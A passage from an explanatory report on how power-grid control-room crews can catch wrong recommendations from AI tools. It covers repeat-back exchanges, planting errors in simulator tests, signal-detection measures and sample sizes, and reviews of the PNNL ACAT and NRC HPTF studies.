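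That question is better than any of the three additions because, like a blind peer check, it doesn't reveal the expected answer. It also keeps the repeat-back short, since the command after a satisfactory answer is still just "Open breaker 12 at Dale." But the operator has to know that breaker 7 matters, and the tool can help by listing the breakers its plan depends on.

A shared radio channel may also help, because a maintenance crew might hear the discussion of breaker 7 and correct a mistake. In the switching manual of Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, *Communications* makes radio the main channel for switching and the telephone a backup, and requires recordings of both.

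No experiment seems to have tested whether receivers object more often when they hear a reason or a source. The case for including them is based on the reasoning above and on related evidence, such as the Beznau crew's opinion that their communication improved when the supervisor explained the plan in plain words.

### A repeat-back between operator and machine

The operator and the tool could also have a structured exchange before anyone telephones Dale. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, proposes something like this for aircraft. Crew resource management trains airline crews to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. Airlines adopted it after a series of accidents in which the crew was at fault.

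One of its techniques is called verbalize, verify, monitor. A pilot states an intended action, such as "I intend to turn right", another crew member verifies that it fits the crew's goals, and both then watch the result. Crew members also learn to volunteer information, and to try another way of communicating if a colleague doesn't respond.

Shively and colleagues want automation to take part in such exchanges by giving the reasoning behind an option, listing the alternatives it considered, and evaluating options that the person proposes. The person should also be able to supply facts that the automation lacks. In their example, a pilot handling a medical emergency knows more than the automation about the hospitals near each airport. They also propose working agreements, made in advance, that specify who does what and under which conditions. The automation might, for example, follow a route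 by itself but ask the pilot to verify it if a hazard appears.

In a simple version for a control room, the tool would display "Open breaker 12?" and the operator would confirm. Like the telephone call, this would not catch a plan that was wrong from the start. It would catch an operator who had clicked on breaker 21, or a voice interface that had misrecognized "12" as "20", and voice errors will become more common if operators talk to their tools.

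A better version would use the exchange to check the tool's assumption that breaker 7 is closed. When the operator accepts the plan, the tool could display "After this, Dale depends on breaker 7" and prompt the operator to enter the breaker's present position and where they read it. If the operator entered "open, switching log", the tool's recalculation would show that Dale had no supply left. The prompt shouldn't show the position the tool has assumed, because a hurried operator would copy it. A working agreement could limit the exchange to breakers that feed customers and let operators accept small generation shifts with an ordinary click.

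There is very little evidence for any of this. Shively and colleagues describe a concept but report no experiment, and they say more work is needed on making sure that people listen to automation appropriately. The closest test is of Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which made no significant difference. That prompt didn't ask for an answer, so a question that operators must answer with a reading might work better, though they might start filling in the answer from memory.

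Crew resource management is a more encouraging example of how a control room could introduce such exchanges. Early courses borrowed from business schools, concentrated on personality and leadership style, and were unpopular with pilots. Their effect on attitudes was hard to measure and to carry over to the flight deck. Over about two decades, airlines moved to teaching specific behaviors that instructors could see and grade in full flight simulators. Control room instructors could likewise grade whether an operator asks for the position of the other supply before ordering the breaker open, because they can hear the question.

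## Testing whether crews catch wrong recommendations

Hearing operators question recommendations shows an instructor that they have learned to ask, but not whether they will catch a wrong recommendation. To find that out, a utility has to give its crews some wrong recommendations in a simulator and count how many they carry out. No utility seems to have published such a test, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

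### Planting the errors

A planted error needs a false entry in the data behind the recommendation and at least one piece of evidence that contradicts that entry. For the Dale example, the instructor opens breaker 7 in the simulated grid, leaves it marked "closed" in the tool's database, and adds that morning's entry to the switching log.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a search for cues. People can fail because they can't get at a cue in time or because they don't notice one in front of them. If the simulator has no switching log, a crew could easily miss the Dale error because it couldn't get at the cue in time, and designers would learn little about the crew. Designers can guard against this by giving the scenario to two or three experienced operators, telling them the recommendation is wrong, and asking them to find out why in the time a crew would have.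 If they can't, the scenario needs more evidence or more time.

The errors should vary, because a crew that has found one stale breaker position will keep looking for others. One recommendation might overstate how much a generation shift reduces the load on a line, and another might rely on a line that is due to go out of service for repair in an hour. The test also needs sound recommendations that look odd, such as an unfamiliar switching plan or one based on a hand-typed value that is correct. Without them, a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

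Errors can also differ in how much harm they would do. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI suggested the best target in five trials out of eight, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one, in random order. Participants got no feedback on their choices, but in a grid simulator Dale would go dark as soon as the crew opened breaker 12, and the crew would distrust every later recommendation. The instructor can avoid this by putting the worst error last or by freezing the run just before the breaker opens.

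### The same error from a colleague

To compare a machine with a colleague, the same wrong plan has to come from the tool in some runs and from a person in others. A crew can't meet the same error twice, so the designers need a twin of the Dale scenario, with the same structure but different names and numbers. If the twin is a town called Milton, four groups of crews could work as follows:

| Group | First run | Second run |
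|---|---|---|
| A | Dale, from the tool | Milton, from a colleague |
| B | Dale, from a colleague | Milton, from the tool |
| C | Milton, from the tool | Dale, from a colleague |
| D | Milton, from a colleague | Dale, from the tool |

With groups of equal size, neither source gains an advantage if Milton is easier or if crews are more alert in the second run.

Test designers also have to decide how realistically to simulate a colleague. The simplest option is to change only the label on the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice labeled as coming from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then give a final forecast. This keeps everything else equal, but an operator tested this way can't question the supposed colleague.

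An operator can question a live colleague, but the colleague may be hesitant with one crew and confident with the next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's simulator programme, the Human Performance Test Facility, addresses this with confederates, members of the research team who play the other crew members from a script. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. In a script for Dale, the colleague would propose the plan in the tool's words. If the operator asked how the colleague knew that breaker 7 was closed, the colleague would answer, "The database has it closed." The colleague would offer to ring the substation only if the operator expressed doubt.

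The test should also include crews that relieve Line 1 without advice. If one in ten of these crews opens breaker 12, then some of the crews that open it after a recommendation would have done so anyway.

### Recording what the crew checked

One crew can accept a wrong recommendation because it never looked at the switching log, and another because it misread the entry. The simulator should therefore record which displays each crew opened and when, along with the crew's phone calls and conversation. The instructor can also ask afterwards what position breaker 7 was in and how the crew knew.

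The designers have to define a challenge before the first run. If the control room requires a meter reading before every breaker opening, a careful crew will take one whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so counting each reading as a challenge would make the crew look suspicious of everything. It is better to count a challenge only when the crew refuses the recommendation, changes it, or holds it until somebody answers a question. The designers should record separately whether the crew eventually opened the breaker, because a crew can challenge a recommendation, get a reassuring answer and go ahead.

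Here are invented results for 100 wrong recommendations:

| What the crew did | Challenged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence against the recommendation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Did not read it | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Records of decisions alone would show only that crews caught 60 percent of the wrong recommendations. The table also shows that 35 of the 40 failures came from crews that never looked at the evidence, so requiring crews to take a reading would probably help more than training them to weigh evidence. This might not raise the catch rate to 90 percent, the rate among crews that looked, because some of those crews may have looked because they were already suspicious. The 15 challenges made without evidence are hard to interpret, and a crew that makes many of them will probably challenge sound recommendations too.

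### Separating judgment from suspicion

Two rates summarize a crew's decisions. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the crew challenges, and the false challenge rate is the share of correct recommendations that it challenges. Both are needed, because a crew that challenges everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion, that wrong ones arouse more on average, and that the crew challenges whenever its suspicion passes a threshold. In the standard version, the amounts for right and for wrong recommendations form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them:

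d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false challenge rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false challenge rate)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. For a crew that challenges 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

c = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51

A crew with a d′ of zero couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all, so a d′ of 1.53 means a fair but far from reliable ability to tell them apart. The positive c means that the crew leans toward accepting recommendations. Berger and colleagues use the same measure for people taking AI advice but with the opposite sign, so a negative value means a leaning toward acceptance. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which sign convention each one uses.

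The measures are most useful for judging training. Suppose the crew above is typical before training, and a control room tries two courses, one that warns crews to be sceptical and one that teaches specific checks.

| Crews | Wrong ones challenged | Right ones challenged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After the general warning | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 |
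| After learning specific checks | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Both courses raise the hit rate to 80 percent, but only the crews that learned specific checks get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The warned crews' hit rate rises because they object more readily.

Overall accuracy would not show any of this. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the untrained crews make 87 correct decisions, the warned crews 76 and the crews with specific checks 89, while a crew that accepted everything would make 90. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also argues for measuring sensitivity and bias separately when people work with AI, since equal performance can hide different thresholds. In its experiments, expertise didn't protect people from threshold shifts caused by how the system presented its help.

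Leaning toward acceptance can be reasonable. According to the theory, the threshold that does the least harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. At the untrained crew's threshold, the curve for wrong recommendations is about 2.2 times as high as the curve for right ones (e^(1.53 × 0.51)). If 2 recommendations in 100 are wrong, right ones are 49 times as common. The crew's threshold is then ideal if accepting a wrong recommendation does about 22 times as much harm as challenging a right one (49 / 2.2). That threshold is probably too lax for opening a breaker that feeds a town and too strict for a small shift in generation, so a test should report the two kinds of action separately.

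d′ and c are based on a model in which suspicion rises gradually, which poorly fits a crew that reads the log entry for breaker 7 and finds a fact that shows the recommendation is wrong. The formulas also fail when a crew catches every error, since z(100%) is infinite. A common correction is to add half a challenge to each count and one to each total, so that six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93 percent. With so few trials, this correction strongly affects the result, so the raw counts should always appear beside d′ and c.

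### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Suppose that crews really challenge 60 percent of wrong recommendations from the tool and 80 percent of those from a colleague. A test should have a good chance of detecting such a difference, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of wrong recommendations needed from each source is

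n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)²

where 0.7 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen percentages. This comes to about 81.2, so the test needs 82.

The formula assumes the 82 outcomes are independent, but they are not if each crew supplies several. Careful crews tend to catch more wrong recommendations than careless ones, so each additional outcome from the same crew adds less information. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong recommendations per crew and r is the correlation between outcomes from the same crew. With six wrong recommendations per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the test needs 164 wrong recommendations from each source, or about 28 crews.

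In matched runs, the same crews get recommendations from both sources. A careful crew raises both rates, so its carefulness largely cancels out of the comparison, and the test can need considerably fewer crews. But crews probably also differ in how they react to a machine, and nobody knows by how much, so it is safer to plan for the larger number.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. Distinguishing a 60 percent catch rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 wrong recommendations from the tool and as many from a colleague. If a test with ten crews finds no difference between the two, that does not show that crews treat them alike.

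Most control rooms don't have 28 crews, so utilities would have to share scenarios and pool results. A small test can still expose a gross failure. If none of eight crews opens the switching log before accepting the Dale plan, the true share of crews that would open it is very likely below about 31 percent (0.69⁸ is about 0.05). That is enough to justify changing the procedure.

### What the ACAT evaluation measured

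Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) to recommend responses to contingencies and tested it in a replica control room. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe an algorithm that compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out steps to reach one. A neural network trained on many simulated cases then checks whether those steps would cause new problems. The recommendation appears as text on a large monitor, and the operator is free to ignore it.

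The evaluation in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems, control room experience and past jobs at several utilities. The researchers said they had only one because of the pandemic and the demands on operators' time.

After a training session, the participant worked through seven scenarios on a standard model grid, once with ACAT and once with only the operations manual, never repeating a scenario on the same day. The researchers measured how long he took, how much he changed the grid and how far it remained outside its limits. They estimated his mental effort from heartbeat variations recorded by a chest strap, and he filled in questionnaires on trust and workload after each trial. A script logged each piece of equipment he operated,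 each new setting and each power flow recalculation.

ACAT made little overall difference to the participant's speed or the quality of his solutions. He was slower with it in four of the seven scenarios and changed the grid more in four. In the scenario where it seemed to help most, he changed the grid only half as much with it, but he took 918 seconds instead of 468, partly because he ran extra checks on the recommendation. He had already solved that scenario without ACAT, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. He trusted ACAT less than the written procedures in five of the seven scenarios.

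The participant's reasons were mostly practical. ACAT identified locations by their numbers in the grid model, but operators know substations by name, so he had to spend time translating. It often recommended cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. He also felt he hadn't used the tool enough to know how reliable it was. One experienced participant was enough to produce these findings, which are useful to the developers.

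The evaluation did not test whether operators catch wrong recommendations. The researchers planted no errors and did not classify ACAT's recommendations as right or wrong, so there is no hit rate or false challenge rate. The participant often disregarded the recommendations, but someone who disregards nearly everything will avoid bad advice even if they can't recognize it. He also worked alone, so no colleague could check him or offer the same advice for comparison.

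One scenario shows why a test should record the final action separately from the analysis. With ACAT available, the participant found a complete solution in the study program. He then carried out a shorter one on the simulated grid, confident that fewer steps would be enough, and left the grid outside its limits. Scoring only the analysis would have missed this mistake.

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports further experiments with operations engineering staff and a recommender that appears to be ACAT. It compares the person with the tool, the person alone and the tool alone. The person with the tool changed generation and other adjustable settings no more than the person alone in 57 percent of scenarios, and less than the tool alone in 83 percent. So people improved considerably on the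 tool's recommendations, but it is much less clear that the tool helped them. The comparison measures how well each arrangement ran the grid, so it can't show which wrong recommendations people noticed.

### Students, former operators and working crews

Researchers often use students because trained operators are hard to recruit. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) describes limited access to operators as a main obstacle to nuclear research, since small samples make it difficult to draw firm conclusions.

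The NRC's programme trains students to operate simplified reactor panels. Hughes and colleagues limit them to tasks that require practised actions or following rules, such as checking a valve's position or watching a gauge, because students lack the knowledge to diagnose a plant. The NRC then tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator and found that their workload was broadly similar to the students', though some details differed.

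That is decent evidence that students can stand in for operators in studies of workload, but not that they would catch the same errors. An operator can find the Dale error by knowing that a town usually has two supplies and wondering why one of them carries nothing. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes operators doing this all the time. An operator who sees zero flow on a line infers that a breaker is open, then asks whether it really is. A student with an hour's training doesn't have this habit, so a student's failure to catch the error shows little about whether a crew would catch it.

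Engineers are also an imperfect substitute for system operators. According to Anderson and colleagues, American operators generally come from line and substation crews or from naval reactors, and they rely on experience, procedures and conversation, whereas engineers rely on calculation. ACAT's participant had worked in control rooms but was trained as an engineer.

Of the NRC programme's experiments, the seventh comes closest to a planted-error test. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that 31 students each followed two simulated emergency procedures of 45 steps. Software assessed each step, and the student approved or rejected the assessment. The researchers told the students that the software was highly reliable but not perfect, and made it wrong on six steps per procedure, for example by reporting an open valve as shut.

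Students made the right decision on 94 percent of the steps that involved checking a reading, averaging about one mistake per procedure. But the software was right on 15 of those 17 steps, so a student who approved everything would have scored 88 percent. The average is consistent with students catching anywhere from about half of the planted errors (if every mistake was approving a wrong judgment by the software) to all of them (if no mistake was of that kind).

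Watkins and colleagues also report students' dependence on the automation, defined as the share of steps on which students followed its recommendation. For the checking steps, though, their formula adds the right judgments that students approved to the wrong ones that they rejected, which measures accuracy. A student who approved every right judgment and rejected both wrong ones would score 100 percent for dependence. The figure of 94 percent therefore does not show whether students relied on the automation too much or too little.

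The other two members of each crew were confederates, so the experiment also could not show whether real colleagues catch each other's mistakes. Watkins and colleagues list the missing team dynamics and the single session among its limitations. They reasonably argue for using novices because operators of new plant designs will lack experience too. That argument is weaker for a new tool in an existing control room, because the operators still know their grid.

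It makes sense to use students to rehearse the scenarios, find confusing instructions and check that the recording works. The results used to make control room decisions should then come from tests with working crews.

### How such a test can mislead

Tests usually make errors more common than they would be in real use. The NRC's software was wrong on 13 percent of steps, and the simulated AI in the target experiment gave something worse than the best answer in 3 trials out of 8. A real tool might be wrong once in 200 recommendations. Researchers have to raise the rate because, at one in 200 and ten minutes per recommendation, a crew would need 200 hours in the simulator to meet six errors. But people who meet frequent errors learn to expect them, so their catch rate will probably be higher than it would be at work.

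The best remedy is to recruit crews who have used the tool for months and give each one a single wrong recommendation late in an ordinary session. These crews bring real experience of the tool's reliability, and each supplies one independent result. However, two conditions then require 164 crews if each crew gets recommendations from only one source. Anderson and colleagues count 180 transmission operators in North America, so the study would need one crew from nearly every operator.

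Crews may also expect a trick, since instructors normally use a simulator to present trouble. An operator who would accept a routine switching plan at work may search the log for ten minutes when an instructor is watching. Designers can reduce this suspicion by including sessions without errors and giving crews another task to concentrate on, such as restoring a line after a storm. They should still tell crews beforehand that an exercise may contain false data, and explain afterwards what they planted.

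The control room can estimate how much expecting errors changes crews' behavior by comparing simulator records with those from the live desk. If operators open the switching log before 90 percent of breaker openings in the simulator but only 30 percent at work, the simulator result overstates how often they would catch wrong recommendations on the job. A high rate of challenges to correct recommendations is another sign that crews came looking for errors.

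Testing crews before and after a course has a similar problem, because crews who miss a planted error in the first test will be more alert in the second, whatever the lessons taught them. PNNL planned to evaluate critical-thinking training for grid operators this way, with a simulated exercise before the lessons and a case study at the end. Giving half of the crews both tests before the lessons would show how much of the improvement comes from having missed an error in the first test.

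Finally, observers may score how well crews use human performance tools and overlook whether they catch the wrong recommendation. Training staff already have forms for these tools, with boxes for whether the crew did a peer check and whether the receiver repeated the instruction. In the Dale example, eight crews could get full marks on the form while only three kept breaker 12 closed. A ninth crew might skip the peer check and still refuse the plan because one operator remembered the maintenance crew's call. That crew would score lowest on the form, although it kept the town supplied.

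The observer should therefore fill in the form without knowing which recommendations are wrong. This also keeps the observer from warning the crew with a glance. Someone else can then compare the forms with the simulator's record of what happened to breaker 12. If crews that did the peer check caught no more errors than crews that skipped it, the utility should look at what the second person was checking before ordering more peer checks.
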